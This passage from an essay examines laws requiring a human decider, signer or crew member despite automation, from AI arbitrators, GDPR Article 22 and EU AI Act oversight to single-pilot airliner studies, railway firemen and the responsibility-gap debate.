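Posner and Saran go further and argue that the judges' apparent weakness is a strength. The bankruptcy judge Norton (2025) quotes their view that human judges can "depart from rules when following them would produce bad outcomes". Posner and Saran also note that GPT-4o decided almost exactly as the students did, and conclude that it must be a worse judge than the professionals unless students make better ones. This second argument is weak because the results that the model and the students reached could be right even if students lack other qualities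 that a judge needs, such as the ability to manage a trial.

The first argument is stronger, but the 2016 study also counts against it. The judges' written reasons did not mention the defendants' characters, although character had influenced their decisions. The judges could have stated sympathy as a reason to depart from precedent, and a higher court could then have considered whether it was a good one. In the lecture, Posner objected that the reasons an AI gives may not be what drives its decisions, but the same seems to be true of federal judges.

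A better reason to be wary of consistency is that if a model misreads a statute, it may misread it the same way in every courtroom. When judges each make their own mistakes, other judges can notice and correct the bad rulings. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) found that different AI models agree with each other on legal questions much more than people do. That agreement doesn't necessarily make them accurate. The paper also reanalyses a study by Choi that asked people and models about the ordinary meaning of words, such as whether a taco is a sandwich. The three models' answers differed from the average human answer by about 20 to 24 percentage points, while a typical individual's differed by 21 to 23. A judge who wants to know what a word means to ordinary people would therefore do about as well to ask one person as to ask a model.

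In another experiment, described by Bar-Ilan University, requiring reasons or supplying precedents affected people but did little to change language models' answers. If so, the duty to give reasons may improve a human judge's decision but not a model's.

Posner and Saran conclude that whether AI could replace judges may depend less on technical progress than on old disputes about what judges are for. That matters for how long the requirement could survive. A licensing board that saw AI outperform engineers on every measure would have trouble arguing that engineers' errors were a virtue. Courts can make that argument about judges, and better test scores would not refute it. (There are also moral arguments for a human judge, which don't depend on skill at all.)

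### Choosing the decider by contract

In arbitration, two companies agree by contract that a private judge, the arbitrator, will settle their disputes, and the courts enforce the award much as they would a judgment. Because the parties choose who decides, they could bring in AI without changing any constitution. In the lecture, Posner suggested that AI might come into use in arbitration before it does in the courts.

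The American Arbitration Association, one of the largest arbitration providers, launched an AI arbitrator in November 2025. The association is led by Bridget McCormack, a former chief justice of Michigan. *All rise for JudgeGPT* (Feiner, 2026) presents the system as a decision-maker that would make mistakes, as judges do, but would never run short of time for its cases. The first version handles construction disputes argued entirely on documents, and both sides must agree to use it. The system summarises each side's claims, lets the parties correct the summary, analyses the evidence and drafts an award. A human arbitrator then reviews the draft, changes it if necessary and signs it.

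Even if an AI drafts an arbitration award flawlessly, a human arbitrator's signature makes the award easier to enforce. French law requires the arbitrator in a domestic case to be a natural person. The US Federal Arbitration Act refers to "arbitrators" without defining them, so a losing party could argue that a program's ruling is not an award. More than 170 countries have joined the New York Convention, which requires their courts to enforce foreign awards. A company that expects to pursue a debtor across borders won't want to test whether each country's courts accept an AI's award when it can cheaply reduce that risk by paying a person to read and sign the draft.

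The parties could also leave the human out and agree to pay whatever sum the program calculates, just as a buyer and seller may agree to accept a surveyor's valuation. If one side then refused to pay, the other could sue for breach of contract, but it would have to persuade a judge and would lose the speed and international reach of an arbitral award. These drawbacks seem tolerable for small disputes between companies that trade with each other regularly. But a contract cannot settle criminal guilt or bind people who never signed it. Arbitration shows how readily parties might do without a human decider where the law lets them choose, but it can take over only part of a court's work.

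### When a score counts as a decision

Far more people face automated decisions about loans, jobs or benefits than have a case before a judge. In the EU, the main rule on such decisions is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. It covers decisions about individuals that are based "solely" on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects, such as the refusal of credit.

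An organisation may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. When it relies on a contract or on consent, the person can still demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the result. The rule is stricter for sensitive data such as health records.

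An obvious way around the word "solely" is to have a clerk approve whatever the computer recommends. European data protection authorities have advised that token approval doesn't count, and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision. A bank whose clerks meet that standard falls outside Article 22. In effect, organisations can choose between real human review of every decision and human review on request.

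The SCHUFA case closed a second gap. SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency, scores people on how likely they are to repay. A bank refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score, and the applicant asked SCHUFA how it had arrived at it. SCHUFA replied that it only supplied information and that the bank had made the decision. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice disagreed, holding that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer a contract. Otherwise the agency could have escaped the rule because it had refused nobody a loan, and the bank because a human employee had sent the refusal.

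This is one of the clearest legal tests for when a deciding rule has turned into a signing rule. It depends on how much the score influenced the decision, regardless of whose name was on the letter, but the judgment doesn't specify how much influence is too much. If a bank's clerks overruled one score in ten, a national court would have to decide whether that showed independent thought or just a few borderline cases.

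Article 22 requires much less human time than its reputation suggests. Suppose a lender makes a million automated decisions a year under the contract exception. If 1% of applicants ask for a human and each review takes half an hour, the reviews would take 5,000 hours a year, the work of two and a half full-time employees. Reviewing every application would take 250 employees. If the lender doubled its business, it would need only two or three more reviewers. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed making the contract exception easier to use, by stating that an automated decision can be "necessary" even if a human could have made it.

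The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since loosened the rule on when a human is necessary. Its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the general prohibition with permission to automate, and kept the tighter restrictions only for significant decisions that use sensitive data. People can still ask for human intervention and challenge a decision. The act also firms up what the human has to do by defining a solely automated decision as one with no "meaningful human involvement", which writes the regulators' advice about token gestures into law.

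### Oversight under the EU AI Act

While the GDPR covers individual decisions, the EU's AI Act of 2024 mostly regulates the systems that produce them. Under Article 14, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret and override the output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. High-risk systems include those used in hiring, credit scoring and education, and those that help judges research or apply the law.

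These articles don't require a person to approve each output. One trained overseer could watch a system that ranks 50 job applicants a day or 50,000, if she could really step in. Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, calls this a capability standard and argues that it is hard to enforce. An inspector can confirm that a company appointed and trained someone, but not that this person would notice a bad result and overrule it. Bauer runs a compliance consultancy, which would gain from doubts about how companies can prove this, but the difficulty is real. The European Commission's draft guidelines on what counts as high-risk are similar to SCHUFA, in that a company can't move its system out of the high-risk category by adding someone who can't overturn the output.

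Biometric identification is the exception, because the rule requires human time for each output. When a system matches a face in a crowd to a name on a list, Article 14(5) forbids the user to act on the match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. If a system produced 600 matches a day and each person took three minutes to check a match, the checks would take 60 hours of work a day, or at least eight people on ordinary shifts. A faster system would require more people. But EU or national law can lift the requirement for police, border and asylum authorities where it would be disproportionate, and these are the bodies most likely to use such systems on a large scale.

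These duties do not yet apply to the systems on the high-risk list. They were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but an amendment that took effect six days earlier postponed them to December 2, 2027. Similar duties for AI inside products such as machinery and medical devices now start on August 2, 2028.

### Human review in American states

The US has no federal equivalent of Article 22, so states have been writing their own rules, usually for one sector at a time. Khan (2026), in *Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age?*, found that these rules vary greatly in what they require of the human. A 2025 Virginia law bars AI from making critical criminal justice decisions without human involvement. Kentucky makes human review of public-sector decisions depend on the level of risk. Under some bills, a business can avoid having to disclose that AI wrote a document just by having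 a person glance at it.

Other proposals would require much more of the reviewer's time. SB 947, a California bill from 2026, would require employers to gather their own evidence about a worker before acting on an algorithm's advice to dismiss or promote them. A Washington bill would forbid schools to discipline students based on a predictive score without an independent human investigation. Faster predictions don't shorten these investigations much, so such rules resemble the engineer's duty to verify soil reports. An Illinois bill would go further and bar AI from specific nursing tasks, such as triage and discharge decisions. In health insurance, Washington now requires a physician to review any algorithmic decision that would deny a benefit, and Texas has prohibited using algorithms to deny benefits.

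Khan says unions are open about supporting many of these measures to protect jobs, whereas the early engineering laws were mainly meant to keep the public safe. A legislature that wants to preserve jobs has less reason to drop the requirement when machines improve.

The cost of human review is harder to establish. California's AB 1018, as legislators debated it in 2025, would have let people opt for a human decision in areas from housing to utilities and appeal automated ones. AEI's *The Hidden Price Tag of California's AI Oversight Bill* (2025) put the cost at $2 million to $6 million per firm over ten years, based on asking four chatbots. Their answers differed by a factor of 13, so the estimate deserves little weight. The state's own analysts expected that costs across its agencies might reach hundreds of millions of dollars a year, but that figure includes audits, notices and paperwork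 as well as human decisions.

### The decision to use nuclear weapons

In November 2024 US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. In the US only the president can order a launch. In December 2024 Congress adopted a policy that AI should not compromise the principle that humans must act to carry out the president's decision. States have used nuclear weapons in war twice, both times in August 1945.

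Many people would put the decision to launch nuclear weapons first among those to reserve for a person. Factories and hospitals don't wait for launch orders, so the requirement doesn't reduce output, and it still wouldn't if the economy grew a thousandfold. If an AI could recognise false alarms more reliably than any general, that would be a reason to have it advise the president rather than decide. The one possible drawback is delay, since a president might have only a few minutes to respond to an attack and a machine could act sooner. A legal requirement can therefore be close to absolute, have the backing of rival powers and last indefinitely without making human work a limit on what the economy produces.

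The US Air Force keeps two officers on duty day and night in each of about 45 underground centres that control its land-based missiles, ready to carry out a president's launch order. No president has ordered the use of nuclear weapons since 1945, but this duty still takes nearly 800,000 hours of officers' time a year.

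## Being present: pilots and train crews

Airline pilots, like missile officers, have to be on duty whether or not anything happens. AI can shorten an engineer's check or a judge's paperwork, but a better autopilot doesn't shorten the flight. An airline that doubles its flights needs twice as many pilot hours, and better machines won't reduce those hours until the rule requiring pilots to be present is changed.

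A presence rule fixes human time per flight or per train, but not per passenger or per tonne, so airlines can still spread pilots' hours over more passengers. A ten-hour flight with two pilots uses six minutes of pilot time per passenger with 200 passengers aboard, and three minutes with 400. Railways get the same effect from longer trains, which don't need bigger crews. At two large US railroads, average train length grew by about a quarter between 2008 and 2017.

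### The captain's authority and the second seat

US regulations make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft and the final authority on how to operate it. She may break other flight rules only as far as an emergency requires. This is a deciding rule, and one pilot can satisfy it. Removing the co-pilot would not change the captain's authority.

A separate rule requires at least two pilots on US airline flights. The EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, says commercial flights there need two pilots at the controls if the aircraft has more than nine passenger seats or is a jet of any size. A pilot may fly alone at night or on instruments only in a turboprop with nine passenger seats or fewer.

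Regulators also set a minimum crew for each type of aircraft when they certify it, based mainly on workload. They have approved some small jets, such as the Pilatus PC-24, for a single pilot, but an EU operator that sells seats on such a jet must still provide two pilots. *Report on the preliminary safety risk identification for SiPOs* (Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck, 2025) gives the number of people at risk as a main reason for the stricter rule on large aircraft. An airliner can carry ten to a hundred times as many passengers as a small aeroplane, so regulators accept less risk.

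### One pilot during cruise

Between 2019 and 2022, Airbus and the business-jet maker Dassault applied to EASA for approval to have one pilot at the controls of large aircraft for part of the journey, according to Travel Tomorrow. EASA commissioned a study of two concepts from a group led by the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre, which completed its main reports in June 2025. Under "extended minimum-crew operations", one pilot flies alone during cruise while the other rests, and both are in the cockpit for take-off and landing. Under "single-pilot operations", there is only one pilot from departure to arrival. Either would have to be at least as safe as flying with two pilots.

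For the cruise concept, Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025), in *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, examined how about 25 situations, from a routine radio call to a hijacking, would change if the second pilot were asleep. They drew on published research, interviews with manufacturers, a survey of 6,300 pilots, and simulator experiments. The experiments in an Airbus A320 simulator tested fatigue, boredom and grogginess after waking. Those in an A350 simulator had lone pilots deal with system failures and a medical emergency. The resting pilot was away for 150 minutes, including time to wake up properly and be briefed.

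In the A320 experiment, lone pilots rated the workload of ordinary flying as comfortable or lower. But they reported being bored throughout, and 80% of the crews reported high levels of fatigue. Several pilots believed they had briefly fallen asleep.

In an emergency, the resting pilot may be barely awake. Earlier research found that sleep inertia, the impaired thinking that follows waking, can last up to 35 minutes. The A320 experiment found no effect of sleep inertia on how crews handled an engine fire, but few crews took part, and the resting pilot was already awake and in the cockpit when the fire started. Crews also said they had trouble working as a team again. Most participants in the A350 experiment had trouble keeping to the recovery period after waking, and several considered a fixed period unrealistic, especially for a captain who wakes to an emergency. If the cabin suddenly loses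 pressure at 35,000 feet, a person has 15 to 30 seconds of useful consciousness. A sleeping pilot would have to wake, understand what was happening and put on an oxygen mask within that time.

The lone pilot also has nobody to catch her mistakes. When a passenger fell ill in the A350 experiment, one pilot chose the wrong diversion airport, and the error went uncorrected until the other pilot returned and they reviewed the decision together. Software could check some predictable tasks, but Rutten and colleagues found no system or procedure that would replace the second pilot's checks on decisions in general.

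Pilot incapacitation is hard to detect. In an old simulator study, a fellow pilot took 90 seconds on average to notice subtle incapacitation, with a range from 30 seconds to four minutes. Rutten and colleagues treat that as the standard for a machine to match, and conclude that no available instrument does. Cameras can track drooping eyelids, though perhaps not through sunglasses, and pilots would probably refuse to wear sensors. Software that monitors for odd inputs has little data during cruise, when a pilot may do nothing for long periods. A flight attendant could check on the pilot every 15 minutes, but cargo flights have no attendants.

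The lone pilot would also have to stay strapped in throughout her colleague's 150-minute rest period, but healthy pilots go only a little over two hours on average between toilet visits. If she couldn't wait, her colleague would have to take over while still groggy.

EASA concluded that, with current cockpit designs, nobody can sufficiently demonstrate that the cruise concept is as safe as flying with two pilots. It did not show that the concept is more dangerous. The manufacturers gave the researchers no details of the systems they planned to add, so the researchers could conclude little about the aircraft that Airbus and Dassault want to certify. But the applicant has to prove safety, so the gaps in the evidence count against the change.

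### One pilot for the whole flight

Incapacitation is much more serious when only one pilot is aboard. Rutten and colleagues cite US accident data for 1980 to 1989 in their report on single-pilot operation. Pilots on charter and similar flights became incapacitated 32 times, and 32 people died, all of them on single-pilot flights. Pilots on scheduled airline flights became incapacitated 51 times, and each time the other pilot recovered the aircraft safely.

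Complete medical incapacitation happens less than once in a million flight hours. Milder, "subtle" incapacitation appears far more common. Pilots in the survey reported noticing it in a colleague about twice per thousand flight hours. The survey didn't define "subtle", and the answers probably include ordinary tiredness, so the true rate of dangerous impairment could be much lower. It could also be higher, because the figure omits cases that the other pilot didn't notice.

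Close to the ground, a backup system would have to notice the problem almost instantly, then abort or complete the take-off, choose an airport, navigate there and land. Rutten and colleagues conclude that the aircraft would in practice have to be capable of autonomous flight, and that the pilot's added value would be making decisions when something unforeseen happened. An aircraft that was safe with one pilot would thus be close to needing no pilot. Some small aircraft can already land themselves when a passenger presses a button, but large airliners don't yet have an equivalent.

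The second pilot could instead sit on the ground. If each flight had its own ground pilot, the airline would save no labour and would depend on a radio link that could fail or be hacked. It would save labour if ground pilots were shared. With one ground pilot for every ten flights, each hour of flying would take 1.1 hours of pilot time instead of two. But two flights might need her at once, and she would be at least as prone to boredom as the pilot in the air.

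### What manufacturers and unions want

Airbus and Dassault want to allow a single pilot in the cockpit during cruise. According to AVweb's *Proposal Launched For Single-Pilot Airline Ops During Cruise Flight Phase*, which cites Reuters, the lone pilots would have to meet higher standards of experience and health. The second pilot could sleep properly in a rest area instead of dozing in the cockpit. Airlines could also cope better with a pilot shortage, because some long flights that now carry three or four pilots could fly with two.

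The labour saving comes from the last of these. A 13-hour flight takes 39 hours of pilots' time with three pilots and 26 with two, a third less. The cruise concept would save nothing on a two-hour flight, which already has only two pilots and would still have both aboard. Even on long flights, the saving depends on a second set of rules, which limit how long pilots may be on duty. Rutten and colleagues assumed those limits would stay the same, so they expected no economic benefit, but they did expect costs for new cockpit systems and some extra training. An airline would therefore need regulators to relax two presence rules before it could send fewer pilots.

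The Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), which represents pilots in the US and Canada, and its international counterpart lead "Safety Starts with 2", a campaign by pilots' unions to keep two pilots on every flight. On December 6, 2026, the International Transport Workers' Federation (ITF) joined them and brought in unions of cabin crew, ground staff, engineers and air traffic controllers. ITF's *Aviation workers unite to keep two pilots on every flight* describes the manufacturers' proposals as cost-cutting. ALPA's president, Jason Ambrosi, argues that two pilots check each other's work and share the load in an emergency, and that one can take over if the other is incapacitated.

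The unions have jobs to protect, but the European researchers also couldn't find a substitute for these functions. A 2024 resolution by the federation's member unions goes further than the evidence, though. It directs the federation to oppose any future cut in crew requirements, even if a new cockpit passed every test.

The subject was sensitive enough to affect how the researchers worked. In *Final report on stakeholder engagement*, Ferraiuolo (2025) writes that EASA asked the project to stop promoting its website, and that the group avoided LinkedIn and public conferences. It concentrated instead on workshops with manufacturers, airlines, unions and regulators.

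### Where the pilot rules stand

EASA originally titled its rulemaking project *Introduction of extended minimum-crew operations (eMCO)*. In January 2025 it moved the target for a decision from 2027 to 2030 (Goytia, 2025, *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030*). EASA's *European Plan for Aviation Safety (EPAS)* (2026) lists the project as on hold, and its title now refers to "smart cockpits" instead of smaller crews. The agency wants manufacturers to prove the new technology in cockpits with two pilots first. It is still writing rules on the trustworthy use of AI in aviation, so cockpits may use AI well before crews are reduced.

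In September 2026, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) withdrew exemptions that had let some pilots with special training fly older Cessna Citation business jets without a second pilot. *FAA Pulls Citation Single-Pilot Authorization* (Godlewski, 2026) reports that the agency did so after a review found "widespread noncompliance" with the exemptions' terms. According to an automated summary published with the article, the accident rate of these jets is twice as high with one pilot as with two. Even if that is right, the second pilot may not account for all of the difference, because professional crews and owners who fly themselves differ in training and experience.

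The FAA may yet restore single-pilot operations of Citation jets. Daleo (2026), in *FAA Weighs Restoring Citation Single-Pilot Operations*, reports that FAA head Bryan Bedford supports exploring a way to do this by approving a modification to the aircraft instead of exempting the pilot.

### The third pilot on United's 737s

Airliners used to carry a flight engineer, who sat at a panel behind the pilots and managed the engines, fuel and electrical systems. In 1948 US regulators required one on large four-engined airliners, using a take-off weight of 80,000 pounds as the main threshold. When jets arrived in the late 1950s, the pilots' union, ALPA, wanted the third seat to go to a qualified pilot, while the engineers' union wanted engineers to keep it. For a while some airlines carried three pilots and an engineer to satisfy both unions. In February 1961 a six-day strike by engineers disrupted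 several major airlines.

In the mid-1960s the regulators dropped the weight threshold for new types of aircraft and began basing the required crew size on workload. Boeing designed its 737 for two pilots, and the FAA certified it for two in December 1967, although it weighed more than 80,000 pounds. From then on, no American law required a third person in the cockpit.

United Airlines began flying the 737 in 1968 with three pilots, as its agreement with the pilots' union, ALPA, required. The aircraft had no engineer's panel, so the third pilot sat on a folding seat behind the other two and had little to do beyond helping with the lookout and the checklists. Southwest Airlines, whose pilots ALPA did not represent, flew the same model with two pilots from its first day of service in 1971. Pilots at Wien Air Alaska went on strike over the third pilot in 1977 and stayed out for nearly two years.

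US rules limited an airline pilot to 1,000 hours of flying a year. If a 737 flew 2,500 hours a year, filling its third seat took at least two and a half extra pilots, and a fleet of 50 needed at least 125. By this rough calculation, such a fleet would have used more than 1.6 million hours of pilots' time that the certificate did not require over the 13 years that United kept the arrangement.

The dispute came to a head when airlines wanted two pilots in the next generation of jets, the Boeing 757 and 767 and a stretched DC-9. ALPA threatened a nationwide stoppage for March 2, 1981, but called it off and agreed to accept the findings of a task force that President Reagan's administration agreed to appoint. The three-member task force, led by former FAA head John McLucas, reported in July. It compared the accident records of jets with two-person and three-person crews, found no sign that the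 third person made flights safer, and concluded that two pilots could safely fly the new aircraft.

The comparison was imperfect because jets with two pilots tended to be smaller and fly shorter routes than jets with three, and because accidents were so rare that a few crashes could change the rates. But a third pilot did not guarantee safety. In December 1972, three pilots let a United 737 fly too slowly on its approach to Chicago's Midway Airport, and it crashed, killing 45 people.

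ALPA kept its word, and United's pilots agreed that year to fly the 737 with two pilots in return for promises about job security. Boeing converted about thirty 767s that it had begun building with an engineer's station, and United received the first 767, with a two-pilot cockpit, in August 1982. The Australian airline Ansett still bought 767s with the engineer's station because of its own union agreement. Engineers also kept working in older jets, which still needed them, and some US passenger airlines employed them into the 2000s.

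### The fireman on the diesel locomotive

Steam locomotives needed a fireman to feed the boiler. In the 1930s American railroads began to buy diesels, which have no boiler to feed, but the firemen's union negotiated to keep its members aboard. A national agreement in 1937 required a fireman on every diesel with more than 90,000 pounds on its driving wheels, which covered nearly all diesels that hauled trains. In 1950 the union struck several railroads for six days to get a second fireman on the largest diesels. The strike failed, but a new agreement that year kept the first fireman. By 1960 diesels had replaced almost all steam locomotives.

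The union argued that firemen still watched for signals and obstacles on the left side of the track, checked the engines and could take over if the driver collapsed. These are roughly the arguments for a co-pilot. The arguments were weaker on a freight train because a brakeman usually also rode in the cab and could do most of the same work.

In 1959 the railroads gave notice that they wanted to remove firemen from freight and yard work. They claimed that outdated work rules, including the use of these firemen, cost them nearly $600 million a year, but they had an interest in a high figure, and it covered far more than firemen. In February 1962 a presidential commission sided with the railroads on the firemen, but the unions rejected its report. On August 28, 1963, hours before a national rail strike was due to begin, Congress passed a law that sent the dispute to binding arbitration, which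 it had never before imposed on a labour dispute in peacetime.

The arbitrators' award that November let the railroads eliminate 90% of the firemen's jobs in freight and yard service, but it protected the people who held them according to seniority. Firemen with ten years' service could generally stay until they retired or were promoted, those with less could be offered another job, and only the newest could be dismissed, with severance pay. The railroads removed about 18,000 positions before the award expired in 1966.

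"Full-crew" laws in several states, which set minimum crew sizes, were a separate obstacle. A 1907 law in Arkansas required six people on most long freight trains: an engineer (the driver), a fireman, a conductor and three brakemen. The railroads argued that the 1963 federal law had overridden these state laws, but the Supreme Court disagreed in 1966. Two years later it also rejected their claim that the Arkansas laws were unconstitutional. The Court reasoned that the evidence on safety was mixed and that legislators should weigh it.

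So the railroads turned to voters. Californians had already voted in 1964 to let the arbitration award apply in their state. Voters repealed full-crew laws in Washington in 1966 and in Arkansas in 1972. Also in 1972, the railroads and the union, by then part of the United Transportation Union, agreed to stop replacing most firemen who left. In October 1985, 48 years after the first diesel agreement, a national agreement ended the fireman as a separate job, except for those who already held it.

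### Two people on a freight train

Railroads later negotiated away most of the brakemen. A typical freight crew shrank from about five people in the 1960s to two by the 1990s, an engineer and a conductor. No federal law set the crew size. In 2014 the railroad BNSF and union negotiators agreed on a plan to run some trains with only an engineer aboard, on lines where a safety system could stop a train automatically, but the union's members voted it down.

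One-person crews had already drawn attention in July 2013, when a runaway oil train killed 47 people in Lac-Mégantic, Quebec. Its only crew member had parked it for the night without setting enough hand brakes. Investigators couldn't conclude that a second person would have prevented the accident, but Canada soon required two crew members on trains carrying dangerous goods.

The US Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) proposed a two-person minimum for train crews in 2016, while acknowledging that it had no reliable statistics on whether one-person crews were more or less safe. In 2019, under a new administration, it withdrew the proposal and declared that states could not set their own minimums. A federal appeals court threw out that decision in 2021.

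The agency tried again and issued a final rule in April 2024, effective that June, that requires at least two crew members on most trains. The rule makes exceptions for some small railroads and for certain one-person operations that already existed, and a railroad can apply to start a new one if it submits a risk assessment. Railroads challenged the rule in court. The agency can also repeal it through another rulemaking, which makes it easier to undo than a statute. A bill introduced in March 2023 would have put the two-person minimum into federal law, but it did not pass during that Congress.

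Some states have also passed laws requiring two-person freight crews, including Colorado and Nevada in 2019 and Ohio and Minnesota in 2023. Ohio acted within two months of the East Palestine derailment, where burning chemicals forced residents from their homes, although that train had three people aboard. Under federal railroad law, a national safety rule generally displaces state rules on the same subject, so these state laws may have little effect while the federal crew rule remains in force.

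### How long the extra person stayed

United flew with a third pilot for 13 years after regulators had found two sufficient, and the last agreement on diesel firemen came almost half a century after the first. In both cases, eliminating the position took more than adequate technology. It also took a strike threat that reached the White House or Congress, a decision by a panel of outsiders that both sides had to accept, and protection for the people already in the job. The railroads had to get a contract, a federal award and a state statute changed separately.

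The legal and contractual requirements also ended in a different order in the two cases. On the 737, the legal requirement ended before the aircraft entered service, and only the union agreement kept the third pilot in the cockpit. In Arkansas, the statute kept firemen on trains for years after the arbitrators had released the railroads from the contract. Repealing a presence rule may therefore free up no labour for a long time if a union contract still requires the worker, and a union's concession may free up none while the statute remains.

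Even so, both jobs disappeared, though today's pilots may not follow. After the flight engineer left, two pilots remained to check each other, and after the fireman left, the train still had an engineer and a conductor. Going from two pilots to one removes the cross-check. If the last pilot left too, nobody aboard could be the pilot in command, so regulators would have to rewrite the rule on who decides as well as the crew minimum. Passengers would also certainly notice an empty cockpit, even if they had never noticed the flight engineer.

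In both cases, the rule eventually ended. The two-pilot minimum has so far outlasted every improvement in automation, including automatic landing, which a British airliner first used with passengers aboard in 1965. But even after those improvements, pilots were still better than the machine at handling the unexpected. If AI surpassed them at that too, the unions would lose their best safety argument, and there is no example of that in the history of firemen and engineers.

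Railways offer an example of removing the last crew member. Since 2018 the mining company Rio Tinto has run iron-ore trains about 2.4 kilometres long through Western Australia with nobody aboard. The regulator approved the system. The trains carry no passengers and run on the company's own line through very sparsely populated country. Staff supervise the network from a control room in Perth, about 1,500 kilometres away.

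## Why require a person who is less skilled than the machine

A regulator that requires only that trains be safe can let them run with nobody aboard, as Rio Tinto's do. Any requirement for an accountable human that exists only to prevent mistakes could likewise be dropped once AI made fewer mistakes than people. But Crootof and colleagues point out that lawmakers may want a human in a process even if she makes it less accurate, because they value something else more than accuracy.

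The economist Daniel Susskind distinguishes outcome-based from process-based reasons for having a person do a task. An outcome-based reason for having human engineers is that fewer bridges fall down. A process-based reason is that a person ought to do the task, however well a machine could do it. This is a moral claim, unlike a preference for handmade furniture, which needn't imply that a factory wrongs anybody. Susskind concludes that a reason which depends even partly on outcomes must give way once machines perform well enough, so only a purely process-based reason could hold however much they improve. He expects even people who hold such a reason to find it harder to stand by as the results they are giving up get better.

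### Something to lose

An engineer can lose her licence over a bad design, and an executive who knowingly certifies false accounts can go to prison. People who stand to lose something take more care, so fewer of their mistakes reach the public. An AI system has no licence or liberty to lose. According to the deterrence argument, the law should therefore require approval from a person who can be punished before the system's work reaches the public.

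The premise that more care means fewer mistakes is weak, because care helps only a person who can find the mistakes. Htin's *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* describes a hospital that uses AI to detect tumours because it picks up pixel patterns that no doctor can see. If the law requires a doctor to verify the AI's findings, she can't, however carefully she looks.

American courts often judge carelessness by the Hand formula, named after Judge Learned Hand. A person is negligent for failing to take a precaution if B < P × L, where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm and L is the size of the loss. The formula assumes that the precaution would have prevented the harm. If a human reviewer can't detect the machine's error, more effort raises B without lowering P, so threatening her with liability doesn't make the harm less likely.

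The threat of punishment is meant to make the accountable person think for herself, but it can make her check less. Htin gives the example of social workers who use software to assess families. People blame them for ignoring the data if they overrule the software and a tragedy follows, and for bias if they follow it and it discriminates. Once everybody knows that the software is right more often than the social workers, agreeing with it is usually easier to defend, which gives them a reason to approve whatever it recommends.

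Deterrence still makes sense for mistakes that take no special skill to find. An engineer can check that the soil report belongs to the right site, that the loads were entered in the right units, and that the AI's maker tested it on this kind of structure. North Carolina's duty to verify the input data requires this kind of check. So the argument supports a signing rule that specifies what the signer must check, but not one that punishes her for missing a flaw no engineer could have seen.

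### Someone to blame

Many people think that when a bridge collapses and kills someone, it must be possible to blame somebody. A machine can't bear blame, so a person has to be in charge. The philosophical version of this argument began with *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004), which argued that nobody can fairly be blamed for some of the things a learning machine does.

Matthias argues that a person is responsible for an outcome only if she had control over it, meaning she knew the relevant facts and could freely choose among alternatives. The operator of an ordinary machine has this control because she can learn from the manual what the machine will do. If it does something else, the manufacturer is responsible. But no manual can fully describe what a machine will do if it keeps learning after it leaves the factory. In one example, a lift system that adapts to a building's traffic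 leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. His company loses money, but the manufacturer could not have predicted the delay, and nobody is to blame.

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applied the problem to war by imagining an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have surrendered. The programmers did not choose the bombing, because they built the aircraft to make its own choices. The commanding officer sent it into battle but did not control what it did. Punishing the machine would be pointless because it can't suffer. Sparrow holds that a war is just only if someone can fairly answer for the deaths in it, and that grieving relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why. He concludes that using such weapons would be wrong.

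A law can't close the gap just by naming a responsible person, because naming an engineer does not give her control, and by Matthias's own test she is responsible only if she has it. He considers having an expert verify every machine diagnosis of lung cancer, and objects that if every machine could have an expert, nobody would need the machine. That goes too far, because the design office with the 20-hour check needs an expert for every bridge, and its AI still lets it design twenty times as many. Matthias is more convincing when he says that supervision fails if the machine knows more than the supervisor or acts too fast for her to follow. Sparrow thinks human approval would work for a while in war, until armies removed the human to keep up with faster enemies.

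A person who is nominally in charge may become what Elish (2019) calls a moral crumple zone. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame for a failure, which protects the technology's reputation. One of her cases is the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away, but the control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the reactor core. The operators thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error. Elish doesn't deny that the operators made mistakes, but managers had tolerated a faulty pipe for weeks, and designers had chosen what the control room displayed.

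In March 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, with a safety driver at the wheel. The software had failed to recognise the pedestrian, and the car's own emergency braking was off because Uber's system was driving. Within days the local police chief said Uber was probably not at fault and the driver might face charges. Uber settled with the victim's family. Prosecutors charged the driver with negligent homicide, and she later pleaded guilty to endangerment. She was partly to blame, because she had been streaming a television show, but Uber had given her the job of watching a machine that usually needed no help.

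Elish also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. People blamed the manufacturer, not the technicians, partly because the technicians had no way of knowing that anything was wrong. The people at Three Mile Island and in the Uber car at least seemed able to intervene. A law that gives a person formal authority over a system she can't really control therefore puts her in the position where people are most likely to blame her unfairly.

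One reply is that the engineer agreed to take the blame, as a government minister accepts responsibility for a department. Nobody forces her to seal a design, and she is paid to do it. Her consent makes it fairer to hold her to account if she had the time and information to refuse, but without them the firm is just paying for a scapegoat.

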